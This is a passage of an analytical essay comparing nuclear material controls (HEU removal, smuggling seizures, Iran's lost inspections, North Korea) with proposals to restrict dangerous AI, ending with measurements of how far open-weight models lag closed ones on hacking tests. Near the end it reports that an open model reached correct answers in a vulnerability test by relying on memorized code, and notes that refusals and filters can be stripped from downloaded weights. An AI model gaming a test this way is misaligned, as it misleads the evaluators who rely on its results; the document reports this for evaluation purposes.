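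By NNSA's count, 33 countries and Taiwan were free of HEU by the end of 2018, when Nigeria sent back the fuel from its one reactor. The count includes some countries cleared in the 1990s. By the early 2020s, NNSA and its partners had removed, or confirmed the disposal of, about seven tonnes of HEU and plutonium and had converted or closed more than 100 reactors and isotope plants. If all of that material were uranium, it would equal 56 significant quantities at 20% enrichment or 252 at 90%.

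Russia diluted a far larger quantity, 500 tonnes of HEU from its warheads, under the 1993 purchase agreement. By the official estimate, that was enough for about 20,000 warheads. American power plants had burned most of it as fuel by the time deliveries ended in December 2013. The seven tonnes are a small fraction of that, but they came from places like university reactors, which often had few guards.

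The remaining jobs are smaller. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* lists plans for FY2027 to ship melting equipment to Norway, dilute the last HEU there and remove excess material from other partner countries.

### Borders and smugglers

Once material is stolen, the last chance to recover it is on the road or at a port. The United States has helped install radiation detectors at border crossings and harbors around the world. They detect plutonium better than HEU, which gives off so little radiation that modest shielding can hide it. In 2002 and 2003 ABC News shipped cylinders of depleted uranium into New York and Los Angeles, and inspectors let them through. Depleted uranium is useless for bombs but gives a signal similar to HEU's when shielded. A 2007 law required foreign ports to scan every container bound for the United States by 2012, but the government has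 never met that target.

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database records incidents that governments voluntarily report. By the end of 2024 it held nearly 4,400 incidents since 1993, of which about 350 were confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. The rest are mostly lost or abandoned radioactive sources and scrap. Only a small number of the trafficking cases involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The database can't include thefts that nobody noticed.

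The known seizures have become much smaller. In 1994 Czech police found 2.7 kg of HEU in a car in Prague, and German police seized about 360 g of plutonium at Munich airport. The main publicly known seizures since 2001, in Georgia and Moldova, total less than 300 g, about 1% of a bomb's worth. In Georgia in 2010, two men hid 18 g in a lead-lined cigarette box, carried it past the detectors on a train from Armenia, and met an undercover policeman posing as the buyer.

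Thieves took kilograms of bomb material in the early 1990s, and police have since caught only grams. This trend is probably the best evidence that guarding and removal worked, but it isn't conclusive. Russia's economy recovered over the same years, so workers at nuclear sites were being paid again and had less reason to steal. Smugglers may also have become harder to catch. Several sellers claimed that their grams were samples from a larger stock, which police never found.

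### How much material remains

The table gives estimates of bomb material stocks at the start of 2025 from *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent specialists. The last column shows the number of significant quantities in one thousandth of each stock, assuming the HEU averages 90% enrichment.

| Material | World stock (tonnes) | In weapons or available for them | Under international safeguards or monitoring | Significant quantities in 0.1% of the stock |
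|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 1,240 | 1,100 | about 8 | 45 |
| Separated plutonium | 570 | 140 | 165 | 71 |
| **Total** | **1,810** | **1,240** | **about 173** | **116** |

If owners kept 99.9% of this material, they would lose enough for about 116 bombs. At 99.99%, they would lose enough for about 12. To lose less than one bomb's worth, they must lose less than about one part in 116,000. Vaccination and treatment don't need to be nearly this reliable, since a vaccine that protects 85% of people is a good one.

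The arithmetic overstates the difficulty in one way, because theft would not be spread evenly across every stock. Most HEU belongs to militaries that guard it as they guard nuclear weapons. But outsiders have to trust the militaries on this, because international inspectors cover less than a tenth of the total. IAEA safeguards apply mainly to countries that have promised not to build weapons, and those countries hold about 4 tonnes of HEU.

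The stocks are no longer clearly shrinking, either. According to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*, countries declared about 379 tonnes of civilian plutonium at the end of 2024, five tonnes (625 significant quantities) more than a year earlier. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes, most of it stored in Britain and France. In October 2025 Russia formally left its agreement with the United States on disposing of weapons plutonium. The United States had already halted its own disposal plan and offered the material to industry.

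### Iran before the strikes

Iran shows how these controls work against a government that resists them. In 2002 an opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched material. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was observing those limits. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and the next year Iran began to exceed the limits.

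In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) said that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and their parts and would not be able to restore it. But inspectors kept measuring the uranium. Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025) says they reported that the stock enriched to 60% grew from 182 kg to 275 kg in a single quarter. That was an increase of more than two significant quantities.

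By June 13, 2025, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had reached 440.9 kg, up 32.3 kg since the May report. The figure is partly an estimate, which the IAEA based on Iran's own information, checks made up to June 12 and calculations from the plants' past output (Euronews, 2025). The stock contained about 264.5 kg of U-235, or about 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. To make weapons of the usual kind, Iran would have to enrich the uranium further, to about 90%, and turn it into metal. IAEA head Rafael Grossi spoke of "as many as 10" bombs, adding that this did not mean Iran had one (Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). Iran says its program is peaceful.

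### The loss of inspection

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning (Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). American aircraft joined the attacks on June 22, and the attacks ended two days later. The IAEA (2025) counted at least seven affected facilities that were known to contain nuclear material.

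The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites, but the UN reimposed sanctions later that month, and on November 20 Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. This chronology comes from *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian outlet Tabnak's text of a later IAEA report.

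In February 2026 Iran wrote to the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable." The agency reported that it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, according to PBS. On February 28 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, partly to keep it from building a bomb. The heaviest fighting ended in April without any agreement on the uranium. After three months of fighting and talks, the agency's assessment had barely changed (Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes*).

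In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On November 13 Grossi told member states that the agency still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg. It had also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium and could not rule out that Iran had diverted material from peaceful use, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Before the 2025 attacks, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily.

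The agency also doesn't know whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium or how many centrifuges it has (Infobae). It has never seen the new Isfahan plant and doesn't know exactly where it is. In June, Grossi said the "widespread impression" was that the uranium had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency has not confirmed this by measurement, and the missing uranium could supply ten bombs.

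On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran let the inspectors back in, noting that the inspectors had worked only at the Bushehr power plant since February. Iran, Russia and China had already said that full inspections could resume only once attacks and threats ended (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief added that the agency must first condemn the strikes (JNS's *Iran*).

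### Two readings of the Iranian case

Supporters of denial can point out that a bomb requires material inspectors can weigh, so governments watched Iran's stock of enriched uranium grow quarter by quarter and had years to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack. No comparable measurement has ever existed for a germ program, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones. More than two decades after Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was exposed, there is still no public evidence that Iran has built a weapon.

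But knowing about the uranium did not make Iran give it up, and neither did sanctions or resolutions. The governments that acted bombed Iran twice in nine months. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, which slowed Iran down. But they also ended the inspections, so outsiders knew less about the uranium than before. The enrichment still needed for a bomb is the easy part, and a small hidden plant might be enough to do it.

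Whether Iran counts as a failure of material control depends on whether one blames the method or the US decision to abandon an agreement that used it. The 2015 deal kept Iran far from a bomb for three years without military force. Critics reply that it only postponed the confrontation, because its main limits would have expired over the following 10 to 15 years and it left Iran's centrifuge industry intact. Even so, the delay had some value, and Iran produced all of its 60% enriched uranium after the United States withdrew. Restricting material gave governments something to bargain over, but they still had to reach an agreement and keep it.

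The wars may also have damaged inspection elsewhere. Both followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. When the United States offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. A government deciding whether to open its sites could reasonably worry that its declarations will be used to choose targets.

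### North Korea

Such a government could also look at North Korea, which expelled its inspectors and now has nuclear weapons. In 1992 inspectors discovered undeclared plutonium work there, which led to a 1994 agreement that froze the country's reactor program for eight years. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count it among nine nuclear-armed states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in its 2025 yearbook that North Korea had around 50 warheads.

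The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and public sources, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). In September 2026 the agency described a new enrichment building at the Yongbyon complex with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges (The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026)). The outside of a further extension was complete by late October. In 2010 North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker about 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades at Yongbyon. If the new cascades are the same size, the new building could hold more than 9,000 centrifuges.

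Denial delayed North Korea's nuclear program but failed to stop it, even though the country was poor, isolated and under heavy sanctions. Denial also helped keep such failures rare. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. North Korea is the only country to have acquired them since 2001, and Libya gave up its attempt in 2003. American alliances also helped limit the spread, because countries such as South Korea and Germany had less need of their own bombs under American protection.

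### Terrorist groups and the credit due to controls

Guarding and removing bomb material works much better against terrorist groups, which depend on material made by others, than against governments, which can build an enrichment plant, wait 20 years and endure sanctions. But when a government does obtain the material or technology, terrorist groups can become more likely to get it too. North Korea has sold nuclear technology abroad, including a reactor that Syria was building when Israel bombed it in 2007, and wartime confusion in Iran could make its uranium easier to steal.

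No terrorist group is known to have made a nuclear weapon or acquired enough material for one. A few have tried. Aum Shinrikyo bought a sheep station in Australia in 1993 and looked for uranium there. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in the 1990s, and Osama bin Laden met two Pakistani nuclear specialists weeks before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Both groups had money and wanted mass casualties, but neither obtained the material. These cases fit the scarcity explanation well, though Aum also failed with anthrax, which it was able to get.

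The lack of a nuclear terrorist attack is only weak evidence that the controls worked. If the chance of an attack were 1% a year, 25 years would pass without one about 78% of the time. At 12% a year, that would still happen about 4% of the time. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 85 security specialists, whose average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years was 29%. If that estimate was correct and the risk stayed constant, the chance of no attack in the 21 years since was about even. The record therefore rules out only the most alarming forecasts, and it can't show how much the controls lowered the risk.

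Some specialists think the risk of nuclear terrorism was always tiny. The political scientist John Mueller lists about 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome, from finding a corrupt insider to smuggling the finished bomb into place. With even odds at each, the chance of success is about one in a million. That calculation treats the obstacles as independent, but a group capable enough to pass the first ten would probably do better than even on the rest. It could also try again after a failure. Several of Mueller's obstacles are guards, accounting and police work, so a low estimate partly reflects controls that already exist.

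Lack of interest or skill may partly explain the absence of nuclear terrorism. The Islamic State held Mosul for three years with two cobalt cancer-therapy machines in the city, an obvious source for a dirty bomb, and apparently never touched them. A group that overlooked those might not have done much with uranium either. Still, a simple bomb made from HEU takes less skill to build than one made from plutonium, and many weapons scientists have considered it within the reach of a capable group that had the material. If they are right, access to the material was the main obstacle for the few groups that wanted a bomb. Better guards in Russia and the removal of HEU from poorly protected reactors therefore probably deserve a good part of the credit, although no one can measure how much.

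## Whether AI resembles bomb material or germs: the two cases

Some specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) want governments to copy the controls on bomb material, because they fear that AI systems could soon help small groups kill very large numbers of people. Others think this kind of help will spread about as easily as germs do, and that governments should put most of their effort into preparing for attacks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear comparison. According to Hatz, critics usually object that AI is useful across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. She still finds the comparison useful, because people can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

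A modern AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer trains the model by having thousands of specialized chips process huge amounts of text or other data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. Training one of the most capable models takes a large data center. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, and anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other computer file. Many companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, and strangers can then run and alter these "open-weight" models on their own machines without the developer's knowledge.

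### Chips and uranium

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, consider which ingredient of AI a government could most easily control. Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute." Data and algorithms are information, so they spread easily, but compute depends on chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and plug in.

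Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are a good place to intervene. Governments can detect large-scale training because it takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. They can keep chips from a buyer much more easily than they can keep an algorithm from one. Computing power is easy to measure and verify. Few companies supply the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary that opposes the nuclear comparison.

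In an appendix to their paper, Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. Both processes are slow and expensive, both depend on equipment that few can make, and both can yield a safe or a dangerous product. They match the chip to the centrifuge, not the uranium, because the chip does the processing. The table lists the main correspondences and their weak points.

| Nuclear technology | Counterpart in AI | Where the comparison weakens |
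|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | AI chip | The same chip serves many harmless purposes |
| Enrichment plant | Data center | Most data centers do ordinary commercial work |
| Enriched uranium | Trained weights | Anyone with the file can copy it |
| IAEA accounts and inspections | Register of chips and their locations | A count of chips doesn't show what their owner computed |
| Radiation detectors at borders | None | Chips give off no radiation |

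Chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one way, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to use this concentration, including an international register of chips, reports from cloud companies on large training runs, and hardware limits on how many chips an owner can link together. The 19 authors disagree about which of these would be wise.

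They also acknowledge the limits of the comparison. Customs officers can't find smuggled chips with the detectors they use for plutonium. Enriched uranium has few uses, so an inspector can guess what its owner intends, but a capable model can be used for almost anything. Governments built the nuclear system over decades, often after a crisis had exposed a gap in it, and they still argue about it.

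The most serious limit of the comparison between chips and uranium is that it fits the making of a model much better than its later spread. A leaked bomb design does little damage to nonproliferation, because many people already know roughly how a nuclear bomb works and that knowledge has not been enough to build one. Publishing a model's weights does a great deal of damage, because a person with moderate skill in machine learning can use them and skip the expensive training. Like a bacterial culture, weights can also be copied while the original stays where it was, so a theft would not show up in the developer's inventory.

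Sastry and colleagues also expect that as chips and algorithms improve, people will need less and less computing power to get any given ability. They suggest that controlling compute may affect when an ability becomes widely available and to whom, but not prevent its spread forever.

### A nonproliferation plan for AI

The most complete plan for AI modeled on nuclear policy is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They worry that AI models with the skills of a good hacker or virologist will let terrorists do what only governments could do before.

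The case for denial rests on a judgment that attackers have the advantage in two fields. In biology, an engineered germ could spread faster than scientists can develop and distribute a vaccine. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, often run old software that they can't easily update, so a weakness can stay open long after someone has found it. If that judgment is right, giving both sides the same AI would help the attacker more.

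A terrorist group could gain access to a dangerous model by training one, taking a finished one, or using one that a company offers to customers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a measure against each route.

Compute security is meant to stop a group from training its own model. Its proponents want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, tracking them and keeping them from smugglers. Exporters would need licenses, buyers would have to account for chips they resell or move, and officials would check the chips' locations against the paperwork. Manufacturers could also design a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, to report the chip's location or disable the chip if someone moves it without permission.

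Information security protects a trained model's weights from spies, hackers and dishonest employees, much as guards and vetting protect a uranium store. It also means not publishing the weights of models that could cause a catastrophe, since a developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

Model safeguards (unrelated to IAEA safeguards) limit what customers can get from a model that stays on a company's computers. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block harmful questions and answers, and check who their customers are. A verified vaccine researcher might get help with virology that an anonymous user wouldn't.

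All three measures have to work, because an attacker can choose the easiest route. They must also work almost perfectly, because a thief who posts one stolen set of weights online supplies everyone who wants it, while a thief who takes 25 kg of U-235 has enough for only one bomb. Refusals and filters offer little protection once the weights are online, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

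The plan is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues address US-China competition separately, through a form of deterrence in which each country could sabotage the other's attempt to dominate AI.

### Capabilities that get cheaper

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) partly in reply to them. She accepts most of their premises: AI could make terrible attacks much easier, some people would attempt them, and society isn't ready. She rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading.

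Her argument depends on a distinction between two targets. Frontier targets are the most capable models at any given time, and these get more expensive to train each year. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage, and the cost of reaching it falls quickly once somebody has done it. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough for their planned attack, not the best one available.

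Suppose, using invented figures, that a model able to guide a novice through an attack costs $100 million to train this year, that the cost of training an equally capable model falls by two thirds each year, and that the cost of training the best model triples each year. A law that covers every training run of $100 million or more would cover the dangerous model now. In three years it would still cover the best model, at $2.7 billion, but it would miss a model as capable as the dangerous one, at $3.7 million. In six years such a model would cost about $137,000. To control the dangerous ability, the government would have to monitor universities and small companies within three years, and within six, anyone with $137,000 to spend.

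Toner makes the same point with a thought experiment in which engineers keep finding ways to build a bomb with less uranium and less enrichment. At first, inspectors could keep watching large stocks and enrichment plants, as they do now. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

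Suppose the amount of U-235 needed for a bomb fell by half every year, starting from the IAEA's figure of 25 kg. After ten years a bomb would take about 24 grams, not much more than the 18 grams of uranium that two smugglers took past detectors into Georgia in a cigarette box. After 20 years it would take about as much U-235 as a tonne of ordinary soil contains. Nuclear physics prevents such a decline, but in AI, Toner writes, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

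The AI Frontiers commentary adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old weapon changes how neighbors treat the country that has it, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is a fair point about competition between governments, since a country with last year's model is only somewhat behind. It is less reassuring about terrorism, because a model that can guide someone through a biological attack can still do so after better models appear, just as an old bomb keeps its value.

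### Adaptation buffers

Toner proposes instead that defenders prepare during the "adaptation buffer," her term for the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. For biology, her examples include screening DNA orders, developing drugs that work against many germs, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease surveillance. For cyberattacks, they include training the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, and getting the best AI models into defensive software early. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these as sketches.

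Governments can gain time to build defenses against an AI ability by delaying its spread or by forecasting it sooner. Suppose that an ability becomes public 12 months after it first appears and that defenses take 30 months to build. If work starts when the ability appears, society is exposed for 18 months. Restrictions that delay the spread by six months reduce this to 12. If testers also forecast the ability a year before it appears, starting work then eliminates the exposure, but it remains 12 months if officials ignore the forecast.

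*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar idea, adaptation, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from an ability at a given level of spread. Developers and governments can limit which models exist and who gets them, but adaptation takes those decisions as fixed and covers the other ways to reduce harm. Climate policy can similarly combine cutting emissions with building sea walls.

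"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy. If a terrorist uses AI to attack a power grid, avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through agreements between countries to prosecute hackers. Defense makes the attempt less likely to succeed, through better security software and shared warnings about new methods. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, through backup systems and plans for rapid repair.

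Adaptation is therefore broader than mitigation. Avoidance includes denying attackers the resources an attack requires, other than the AI model itself. Toner's DNA screening works the same way. People who compare AI with germs often propose restricting access to the germs themselves, because they think a physical sample is easier to withhold than a file.

### The objection to a single control point

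In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable, at great cost, because weapons depend on a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. AI has no equivalent, in their view, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months.

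They also call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on one control point. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier fails everywhere at once, leaving countries that relied on it with few other defenses. Resilience spreads defenses among many institutions, so one failure matters less. In the earlier model of expected loss, a country that trusted such a barrier would see little reason to spend on mitigation until the barrier failed.

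Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the history of computer security. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them, but so could the companies that wrote the software, and those companies knew their own systems better and had more reason to keep searching. They also learned to release fixes faster and to pay outsiders who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, since for a time 15-year-olds could shut down leading shopping sites and search engines.

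In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept one similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, since both need physical inputs that few countries can make. But they point out that governments can tell a nuclear power program from a weapons program by its equipment and fuel, whereas the same AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They conclude that a government may be able to limit who builds the most advanced models but will find it nearly impossible to stop a finished model from spreading. They would rather negotiate rules on how governments use AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for encounters between their warships.

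### The cost to liberty

Kapoor and Narayanan think that strict denial would require ever more control over people who have done nothing wrong. Export controls on chips are a modest step, but to keep a dangerous ability from everybody, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to capable models that companies sell online, probably through licenses. The burden would fall mostly on developers and ordinary users, not terrorists. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of denial to say in advance where they would stop, for instance whether they would limit the movement of AI researchers between countries.

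Officials have tried to restrict information and software before. In 1995, after a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing bomb-making instructions online, and Congress eventually passed a narrower law that required intent to assist a crime. In the same decade the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped the investigation and relaxed the export rules, and online banking came to depend on encryption. The encryption case shows that officials can misjudge a technology, but encryption never threatened to help one person cause an epidemic.

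Defenders of denial can reply that the liberty argument depends on how long the controls last and how much they cover. A rule that applies only to a few companies with enormous data centers doesn't affect a student with a laptop. Sastry and colleagues recommend this kind of narrow rule and would exempt small-scale computing from any controls. But Toner's argument still applies, because a rule limited to giant data centers stops covering a fixed capability once smaller ones can reproduce it. A government probably can't keep the controls both narrow and effective against terrorists for many years.

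In 2026 the US government briefly turned to the stricter kind of control. The Trump administration banned worldwide access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model because it feared they would help hackers. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The article recommends using the time before the next such model to hire technical staff, strengthen defenses against misuse, and settle on standard ways to evaluate open models.

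Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that officials prefer restrictions because the president can restrict a few companies on his own authority, while resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies. In 2001 countermeasures were the more convenient choice, since the government could buy vaccine without a treaty. If institutions shaped biodefense by favoring whatever one government could do alone, the same preference could now push AI policy toward denial, whether or not AI has a scarce input.

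### The risk that adaptation comes too late

Toner acknowledges that her approach might not work. If AI advances very fast, governments may face several new dangers at once, along with economic and political upheaval, and she is not optimistic about how society would fare. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Some defenses, such as replacing the software that runs a power grid, may take too long.

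The biodefense record adds to this worry. After 2009 the government went 11 years without rebuilding its mask reserve, and its rule on verified DNA screening came 24 years after the polio experiment. Officials had warning in both cases. An adaptation buffer of a year or two would require them to act many times faster than they did then.

This is the best argument for denying access to models even if the denial can't last. But temporary denial would only delay an attack unless governments used the time to prepare for it.

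In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that controls based on nuclear safeguards are no longer sufficient, because nobody can monitor a model that a terrorist runs on his own computer. They propose a global tax on AI products, set according to how much each could help with weapons, and would spend the revenue on security. Developers could reduce their tax by building tools that detect smuggling or guard nuclear plants. The tax would give companies a reason to restrict their riskiest models, but it would also need agreement among many governments, and the biological inspection protocol failed because governments could not agree.

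The two camps are closer than their language suggests. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung worked on both the chip paper and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which presents adaptation as a complement to limits on models. Toner favors keeping new models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting access might help in the short run. Toner thinks Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent the spread indefinitely, but she adds that many other people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a delay of a year or two. Much of the remaining dispute is about how long a delay can last, how much it burdens people who aren't terrorists, and whether governments would use the time.

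### Three different threats

The phrase "AI-enabled threats" covers at least three problems: help with a biological attack, help with a cyberattack, and the training of the most capable models. People disagree partly because they have different problems in mind.

Help with a biological attack is a fixed capability, so by Toner's reasoning it will get cheaper and spread. In that respect it resembles germs, which nobody can count or recall, but advice alone makes nobody ill. The attacker still has to get an organism, grow it and release it, and Kapoor and Narayanan stress that each step needs materials, equipment or practical skill. If skill is the main barrier, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, the danger depends mainly on whether a model can replace the experienced colleague who explains why a culture died. If it can, physical controls such as DNA screening would matter more. The case for restricting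 the model itself is also stronger here than for other kinds of misuse, because the possible harm is very large and a treatment may not exist. Anderljung and Hazell favor limits on access under those conditions.

Cyberattacks fit the germ reading even better. They too call for a fixed capability, but an attacker needs no dangerous organism or laboratory, and a model that can find a flaw may also be able to exploit it within hours. Chyba put cyberweapons at the opposite end of his spectrum from nuclear weapons for a related reason, which is that inspectors would have to watch so many computers. Unlike doctors, defenders can use the same model to find and remove a flaw before anyone attacks. That works well for a company that updates its software every night, but badly for a hospital or water utility that can't shut down old equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues may therefore be right about infrastructure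 even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about browsers and phones.

Training the most capable models looks most like making bomb material. It currently takes an enormous number of advanced chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that a satellite can see. Toner exempts frontier targets from her argument, writing that chip export controls are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Those limits act mainly on governments and large companies, so they have more in common with the older tradition of nuclear nonproliferation between states than with efforts to stop terrorists from stealing bomb material. They could still affect terrorists indirectly, because a dangerous ability usually appears first in a large training run, and whoever controls the model then can test it, warn the people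 who would have to defend against the ability, and decide when to release the model.

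## The evidence on whether dangerous AI can be kept scarce

Researchers can estimate how long an adaptation buffer lasts by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own computers. They measure how long ago a closed model first did as well as the current best open-weight model on the same tests. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months. If the lag were ten years, governments could guard leading models a little as they guard bomb material and still have time to prepare.

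### How far open models lag

In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general ability, reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The previous October it had estimated a gap of about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings. Also in May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI, estimated that one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026).

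*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to someone with ten years' experience. It also had models attack simulated company networks. One network required a 32-step attack across about 20 computers, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

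The best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In the simulated network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and a stalled model may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag behind closed models was six to ten months.

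Three months after AISI's tests, Barry reported Epoch AI's result for the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source and date | Open model | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 |
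| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | about 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

(CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled, and the two July figures count the months between the releases.)

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by two or three months because the testers used different tasks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. Correcting Epoch AI's four-month estimate for this would make it nearly eight months. But the post also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting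 companies, which may serve degraded versions.

A model may also remember an answer instead of working it out. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, memorized code contributed to the answer. Irregular has seen the same behavior in closed models, so it is unclear how memorization affects the lag between open and closed models.

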